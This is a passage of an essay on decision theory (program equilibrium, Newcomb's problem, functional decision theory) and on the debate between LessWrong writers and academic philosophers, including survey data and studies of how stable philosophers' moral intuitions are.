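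2. Peano arithmetic can establish this from the code, so it proves □p → p.
3. Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955, states that if Peano arithmetic proves □p → p, then it proves p.
4. A proof of p therefore exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

Without Löb's theorem, mutual defection would look just as consistent as mutual cooperation, with each copy failing to find a proof because the other had failed. The argument also covers two FairBots with different code. If A and B are the statements that each cooperates with the other, Peano arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A, so it also proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Löb's theorem then gives A ∧ B.

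Possible worlds are a convenient way to calculate what such programs do. In provability logic, the worlds can be numbered from 0 upward, with each world having access to all the lower-numbered ones. Every boxed statement is true at world 0, because there are no lower worlds to check. We can then work out the answer at each higher world in turn, and the answer that eventually stops changing is what the program does.

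| World | FairBot against its copy (p ↔ □p) | FairBot against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects |
| 2 and above | cooperates | defects |

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it would gain by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

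The paper is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint about undefined operators, because its box has an exact meaning. A computer can check whether something is a proof, and two of its authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results. Using the paper's possible worlds doesn't require deciding whether they exist. But the paper counts against his broader claim that searching the literature takes a designer more effort than it is worth. Besides Löb's theorem, Barasz and colleagues used the possible-worlds methods associated with Kripke and a textbook by the philosopher George Boolos. People studying "necessarily" had developed much of this mathematics, and it also worked for "provably".

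Researchers still use the result. The 2016 paper extends Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix. Barasz and colleagues were modest about applications, since real agents seldom have perfect access to each other's code and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

### Newcomb's problem and Yudkowsky's own theory

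Barasz and colleagues compare their game to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected you to take both.

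Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth only $11,000, so they take one. Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best effects. Nothing they do now can change what is in the opaque box, so they take both, which always gets them $1,000 more than taking one.

In 2010, Yudkowsky set out an alternative, timeless decision theory, in a paper of over a hundred pages. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presented its successor. Under both theories, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A good predictor has in effect worked out the same function, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the function's output were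 "one box", she would have predicted that, so the agent should take one box.

They don't treat every correlation this way. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Whether you have the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of your decision, so refraining won't protect you, and a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke. An evidential decision theorist, on the usual account, refrains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim to get the best result in both cases with a single rule.

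A mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so to ask what would happen if it had another, the agent must suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares write an operator called "true" for this supposition but say it isn't clear how to define it. Instead, they require somebody to supply a graph showing what depends on the function's output, and they admit they don't know how to construct such graphs in general.

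By the standard of the 2008 essay, this is a bounce, because the hard part of "what would happen if I chose otherwise?" is left first to an undefined operator and then to a graph supplied from outside the theory. Pearl's causal graphs, which Yudkowsky held up as a model of reduction, by contrast come with an account of how to discover them from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They consider it a technical problem, since people seem to reason well enough about what others predict they will do. A philosopher could defend the use of "possible" in much the same way.

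### How decision theorists received it

In 2011 a commenter called djc, whom other users identified as David Chalmers, reported under Muehlhauser's essay *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* having sent the timeless decision theory paper to five of the world's leading decision theorists. djc wrote that those who replied "clearly hadn't grasped the main idea" and, given who they were, concluded that the paper wasn't clear enough.

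A philosophy journal rejected the functional decision theory paper after a round of revisions. Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why. He had recommended major revisions and thought the paper made a significant point. But he found it unclear and inaccurate about the theories it attacked, and it overlooked similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. He denied that the authors' status as outsiders had anything to do with the rejection.

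Later events support him. Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and Soares defended the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. They offered new counterexamples to both standard theories. Working outside the discipline seems to have delayed serious criticism of Yudkowsky's work by about a decade, mostly because the experts couldn't follow him or didn't recognize their own views in his account. It may also have helped him to ask what sort of agent to be, a question academic decision theorists seldom discuss. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) rejects the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* but praises Yudkowsky's community for asking that question.

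MacAskill's best-known objection to functional decision theory is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor left a note saying that she simulated you, expected you to take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe. Under functional decision theory, you should take Left, because if your decision function's output were "Left", she would almost certainly not have planted the bomb. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, people who know exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

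Abram Demski, a decision theorist then at MIRI, replied that a policy should be judged by the odds that held before the prediction. Always taking Right costs $100 every time, while always taking Left costs nothing except in one case in 10²⁴, when you burn to death. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify whether the simulated you saw a bomb. If the simulated you saw none, seeing one means the predictor has made her rare mistake, and you should take Right even under Demski's kind of theory.

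A simpler reply uses a bet on a fair coin. If you lose, a predictor asks you for $1. If you win, it pays you $2, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. MacAskill's principle tells you to keep your dollar once you have lost, so a predictor who knows you follow it will never pay you when you win. People who would pay gain 50 cents per bet on average. This seems a stronger case than Bomb for the functional theorists, because the sacrifice is small and the benefit is easy to see.

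In Schwarz's own example, a blackmail victim can escape ruin by paying $1. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* calls several of his criticisms unfair or plain wrong, and one common complaint is that he relies on situations that could never arise. Schwarz answers that they can arise because his predictors are fallible. He agrees that selfish agents who follow the theory often do better on average, but he would rather ask which choice is better in the situation a person is actually in, however it came about. He says he can't prove that this is the right test. Neither can Yudkowsky and Soares prove theirs, so the two sides lack a shared test, as McAllister said in 2008 that philosophers do.

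A more technical criticism is that functional decision theory doesn't define which things depend on your decision function. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like your decision function, so the theory would apparently tell you to take both boxes, although much of its appeal was that it favored one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Without a definition of this dependence, he says, the theory is a "promissory note". Demski replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because the name was meant to cover a family of theories, and that an older member of the family, updateless decision theory, is precise for many single-player problems.

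Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that Newcomb's problem has gone 57 years without a consensus and argues that causal decision theory is right in every concrete version of it. If the predictor simulates your thoughts in full, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Your choice may well cause the million to be there, so even a causal decision theorist should take one box. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also finds no consensus and proposes to rebuild the subject on the kind of causal models that statisticians use. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) repeats the objection about impossible suppositions.

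Alexander Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* he thinks that objection can be answered. Most people don't know which function describes their decisions. They can suppose that they had a different one, which is possible, and the theory still gives the verdicts its defenders want in the standard cases. The difficulty returns for an AI that can read its own source code and is certain which function it runs. For that case, Kocurek points to several existing accounts of impossible suppositions. One, which philosophers had been developing since the 1990s, adds *impossible* worlds to the usual possible ones.

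## Muehlhauser's diagnosis and the philosophers' replies

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had never heard of a central collection of the kind of philosophy he wanted. This puzzled Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a philosophy blog and thought hundreds of philosophers were doing that kind of work. In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, posted on 20 March 2011, Muehlhauser argued that LessWrong's usual positions had been standard for half a century in a movement called Quinean naturalism.

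The movement takes its name from W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher who thought philosophy was continuous with science. Quine proposed studying how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to a picture of the world, which makes the theory of knowledge a branch of psychology. He preferred to dissolve or reframe traditional questions, and he had little patience with arguments over the meaning of vague words like "knowledge". Yudkowsky's approach is clearly similar. Muehlhauser added that Quineans are a minority and most philosophers still work without much cognitive science.

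Yudkowsky replied in the comments that merely calling the theory of knowledge a part of psychology doesn't explain how people think or how to build an AI. He wanted readers to assume naturalism and move on, and he expected that the philosophers who argue for it would teach bad habits of thought. He asked Muehlhauser for one question that Quineans had dissolved into a cognitive algorithm, with a sketch of the algorithm. He also asked him to stop linking to books on Amazon, where he would click "Surprise me" ten times looking for a dissolution and then give up.

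Muehlhauser said he was drafting a post with an example. Meanwhile, he listed more than 20 useful contributions from mainstream philosophy, some of which he counted as dissolutions. One was Dennett's book on how evolution produced the experience of free will, and another was the work of Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist who used brain scans to study moral judgment. But the entries ran to a few sentences at most, and none laid out a procedure the way Yudkowsky had with his route planner.

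### Who gets the credit

Yudkowsky often accepted the work on the list but denied that philosophy deserved the credit. He knew of Alfred Tarski as a mathematician, and said that people could find Tarski's work, which included a precise definition of truth for formal languages, by studying mathematics. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the future of humanity, was a friend from the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits. To Yudkowsky, reading Bostrom therefore showed the value of reading famous transhumanists. He acknowledged Dennett as an exception. He had read about Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, but couldn't recall ever using it.

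A commenter accused him of defining philosophy as whatever he didn't like. This is a good objection to the claim that philosophers produce almost nothing useful, because under that definition hardly any example could count against it. It doesn't weaken his practical advice much, since a student who takes a logic course will probably come across Tarski anyway.

Yudkowsky's answer about Pearl was mistaken. He recalled that most philosophers at the time had called causality an illusion of correlation, and he asked whether Pearl had ever named a philosopher who was getting it right. Another commenter pointed out that Pearl's book contradicts this. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had developed the approach that explains causes by what would have happened without them, and James Woodward had done very similar work to Pearl's in a philosophy department. Lewis and Stalnaker used possible worlds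 to define "would have happened". Yudkowsky's favorite example of a successful reduction therefore owed something to the kind of philosophy he had attacked in 2008.

By the end the two men were close to agreement. Yudkowsky said that philosophers can be useful and that it sometimes helps to use their vocabulary. But he said he had worked out his positions when Friendly AI required them, and only afterward looked for the nearest philosophical equivalent, which was never quite right. Some wheels, he wrote, are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". Muehlhauser took his word for this, agreed that it is sometimes true, and lost interest in whether LessWrong counted as a branch of mainstream philosophy. Another reader asked Yudkowsky which of the philosophers' versions he had studied and what was wrong with them, which anyone would need to know to check whether reinventing them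 had taken less work.

### Seven causes of a disease

Eight days after the first post, Muehlhauser published *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*. He wrote that he probably agreed more with Yudkowsky than with many, perhaps most, LessWrong readers about the value of mainstream philosophy. He thought analytic philosophers were clearer and more rigorous than other philosophers but relied on intuition without understanding how brains produce it. In his view, even the Quineans produced less of value for the amount they wrote than statisticians or behavioral economists, and he suggested several causes.

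- Many philosophers have picked up the idea, often from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that philosophy is supposed to be useless. Michael Bishop, a philosopher, reported that colleagues commonly complained that his 2004 book was too useful.
- Most philosophers don't understand the basics, so naturalists spend their time finding new ways to argue that people are made of atoms and that intuitions don't trump science.
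- Philosophers look backward, and even naturalists keep reinterpreting David Hume and John Dewey.
- Naturalists trained in traditional philosophy tend to adjust its ideas when they ought to start from scratch.
- Many of them haven't studied cognitive science or AI. Muehlhauser thought AI would keep them honest, because nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language.
- Journals favor established debates. It is easier to publish on why intuitions can't settle cases like the stopped clock than on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself.
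- Much of the useful work is behind the cutting edge. Chalmers had written the best summary of the argument that self-improving machines could lead to an explosion of intelligence, but Muehlhauser thought Hanson and Yudkowsky had got further in a 2008 debate.

Muehlhauser offered these explanations as hypotheses based on thousands of hours of reading, and gave no figures. Some of them may be effects of philosophy's problems rather than causes. For example, philosophers may keep going back to Hume because they haven't agreed on what he got right, whereas physicists have agreed about Newton and can ignore his books.

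Muehlhauser estimated that about 95% of philosophy was of no use to him. He made exceptions for Bostrom and Dennett, whose work he considered good and cutting-edge. He also saw a use for philosophers who argue for atheism, since he had been a fundamentalist Christian until he read some of them. But he advised anyone with a new problem to try cognitive science or AI first, and to ask a well-read friend which philosophical works were worth reading.

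Muehlhauser advised writers to keep articles short, with one or two main ideas, explain the context and goals at the start, use standard terms, cite the relevant literature, and ask others to criticize drafts. He also told them to treat their own intuitions as the output of cognitive algorithms, which he called the central rule, and not to dwell on dead philosophers or arguments about words. Academic philosophers already follow many of these rules, which fit Yudkowsky's habits badly. Muehlhauser himself complained that Yudkowsky had scattered his best ideas across hundreds of posts in a vocabulary of his own. Decision theorists had trouble with Yudkowsky's paper, which suggests that the advice was good.

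Muehlhauser was running Yudkowsky's institute by December 2012, when he proposed in *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant* that philosophy students learn logic, probability, computer science and the psychology of human error before tackling the big questions. He told a commenter that he didn't expect to change universities quickly enough to matter, and was writing for amateurs and for students who wanted to work on Friendly AI.

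### A case for ignoring the profession

The most sympathetic reply from a philosopher came from djc, a commenter whom others took to be Chalmers. djc thought it "perfectly healthy" for people on LessWrong to mostly ignore professional philosophy, and wanted a list of LessWrong's best ideas so that philosophers could benefit from them. But djc disputed Muehlhauser's account of LessWrong's intellectual ancestry, calling its view "logical empiricism with a computational twist". The logical empiricists, of whom Rudolf Carnap was the most important here, tried in the 1920s and 1930s to tie meaningful claims to logic and observation.

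Muehlhauser answered that logical empiricism was basically dead as a movement, while Quine's movement was still a major force. That is true, but djc had noticed that Yudkowsky was partly on Carnap's side. Carnap once tried to construct all scientific concepts step by step from a small base, and Quine proposed turning to psychology because he thought such constructions could not succeed. Yudkowsky wanted both the psychology and a construction precise enough to program.

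djc also argued that philosophers sometimes make progress by working in relative isolation, where they can follow their assumptions through instead of constantly defending them. They will make mistakes and reinvent things, but they will also have new ideas, and engaging with critics too early can reduce all three.

Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, provides some evidence for this. Reason offered bounties for clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas Yudkowsky presented as his own, but concedes that the question proved too big to settle. Yudkowsky had already named several of his sources, including the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James. Reason concludes that analytic philosophers reached a similar view of language earlier, by a different route, but were slow to change their methods to match it. Influence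 is also hard to trace in the other direction. Yudkowsky recommended settling verbal disputes by banning the disputed word and having people say what they mean without it, and Chalmers published a nearly identical method several years later.

### Keeping the tradition

Mark Linsenmayer, a host of the philosophy podcast *The Partially Examined Life*, thought it was a mistake to throw out most of the philosophical tradition just because its authors knew nothing about cognitive biases. He offered Chalmers as a better model than Yudkowsky. Chalmers keeps up with the science in his field, yet still takes metaphysical arguments seriously and thinks consciousness may be a problem for physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

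Muehlhauser's answer, *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (January 2013), was milder than his earlier essay. He denied that philosophy is useless unless it rests on brain science, and cited progress by Hume and the logician Gottlob Frege. He claimed instead that science undermines particular methods. Psychologists have found that people don't store most concepts as lists of necessary and sufficient conditions, so a philosopher could waste years looking for such a list for "knowledge". He still thought almost all philosophy was useless for finding out what is true. Invoking Sturgeon's Law, he estimated that perhaps 88% of physics and 99% of philosophy is "crap". He thought Chalmers wrote more clearly than Yudkowsky but that Yudkowsky chose more important topics.

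The figures were more or less a joke, but commenters saw problems with the argument behind them. Sturgeon's Law is no special criticism of philosophy if every field is mostly bad, and psychology may not be a safe tool for repairing philosophy if it is mostly bad too. The second worry looks stronger now than it did in 2013, because psychologists have since failed to replicate many well-known results. Another commenter asked why philosophers shouldn't use tidier concepts than ordinary people do, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. The psychology of concepts is no argument against doing this, because its criticism applies only to philosophers who claim to describe the concepts people already have.

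Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher of science at the University of Illinois, read LessWrong as a graduate student. In a 2020 interview, part of which Reason reprints, he recalled that it seemed like the work of smart graduate students who lacked the professional vocabulary. He didn't think they were doing anything far from what philosophers do, because he doubts that philosophy is a single activity. He listed several departments with a similar outlook, including Carnegie Mellon's, which Clark Glymour built on the model of engineering. *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant* points out that Glymour's work on causal networks is widely used in AI. Glymour, a philosopher, therefore did much the same kind of work that Yudkowsky admired Pearl for.

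Livengood found it unsettling that philosophers have no agreed rule for settling disputes, but he thinks they make progress when ordinary, competent people work on narrow problems with formal tools and experiments. His example is what they have learned about inductive reasoning since Hume. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, raises doubts about this way of working. It reports that philosophers have adopted a scientific model of inquiry and publish more than they used to, but still don't converge on the big questions. Many spend years on narrow papers that very few people read, and the paper discusses whether this makes academic philosophy "somewhat absurd".

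### How much philosophers disagree

Yudkowsky's complaint that he couldn't look up an answer is partly a factual claim, and the 2020 PhilPapers Survey is good evidence about it. About 23% of the philosophers invited, 1,785 in all, completed the survey. On free will, 59% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. 19% believed in a free will that requires determinism to be false, and 11% thought there was no free will. On zombies, 16% said they were inconceivable, 37% that they were conceivable but impossible, and 24% that they were possible. The rest gave other answers.

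More than half therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that zombies are impossible, and more than half were compatibilists. But a majority of this size does not make a view the standard answer, and opinion shifts slowly. Among philosophers who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views moved by less than two percentage points on the survey's measure, while support for the view that zombies are possible rose by about three.

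In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers treats this lack of agreement as a problem for the discipline. He says philosophers clearly make some progress, but there has not been "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions. By "large" he means as much as in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period.

1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs.
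2. If they haven't converged on answers, they haven't converged on true answers.

The second premise could fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, but Chalmers finds that implausible. To support the first premise, he cites the 2009 survey, in which the leading answer had less than 60% support on 23 of 30 questions. He also compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more. None of Russell's problems had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close.

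One objection is that philosophers lose credit for their successes, because a subject like physics or psychology leaves philosophy once people learn how to answer its questions. Chalmers replies that this would explain why philosophers have converged so little on the remaining questions, but it wouldn't show that they have converged more. He also admits that a proper test would need surveys of several fields in 1809 and 1909, which nobody conducted.

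All this supports Yudkowsky's complaint about philosophy as a reference work. It doesn't show that philosophers have lax standards, because they may instead lack a shared test, as McAllister suggested. Agreement alone wouldn't make an answer safe to use either, because a profession with shared biases could agree on something false.

The survey also bears on Muehlhauser's picture of the profession. Half the respondents called themselves naturalists about philosophical method, so Quine's allies are not a small minority. But 73% believed in a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience), which Quine rejected, and 71% counted conceptual analysis among the most useful or important methods.

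### Whether expertise steadies intuitions

Philosophers often answer doubts about intuition by claiming that their training should make their judgments about imaginary cases more reliable than ordinary people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with moral dilemmas, including two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Push, the bystander saves the five by pushing a heavy person into the trolley's path.

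Some participants saw Switch first and others saw Push first. The order shouldn't matter, but people who had already condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly, and so were more likely to rate the two acts as equally good or bad. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave the figures in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011).

| Share who rated the two acts equally | Switch first | Push first |
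|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the cases also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. At the end, participants said whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect implies. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first agreed, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that some philosophers had judged the cases first and then chosen a principle to fit.

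Schwitzgebel and Cushman then gave philosophers a better chance to resist the effect of order. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems or said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand.

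The same participants chose between two responses to a disaster. For example, a disease will kill 800 people, and one program would save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

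The effect on principles, however, did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% did after seeing the other case first. Only 66 of them had taken a version close to the original, which is too few for a fair comparison. Still, the claim that order changes philosophers' principles is much less secure than the claim that it changes their judgments about cases.

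Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) notes that other studies have since confirmed the main finding. That finding is a serious problem for anyone who treats a philosopher's immediate reaction to a case as strong evidence. But the experiments used a few moral puzzles on a questionnaire, and philosophers normally use such cases as part of a longer argument, comparing them with other cases and with competing theories. The experiments don't show how philosophers would judge after months of that work, and they don't cover intuitions about consciousness or logic.

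The studies do raise a difficulty for Muehlhauser's proposed cure. In the second study, 62% of the philosophers already knew about the effect of describing options as deaths or as lives saved, but they were no less susceptible to it than the others. The effect is one of the best-known findings of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist named in the title of Muehlhauser's retraining post. Muehlhauser could answer that he recommended daily practice, "like piano training", and not just reading. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also suggest training, with feedback on people's mistakes, but that feedback would be hard to provide where philosophers disagree about what the mistakes are.
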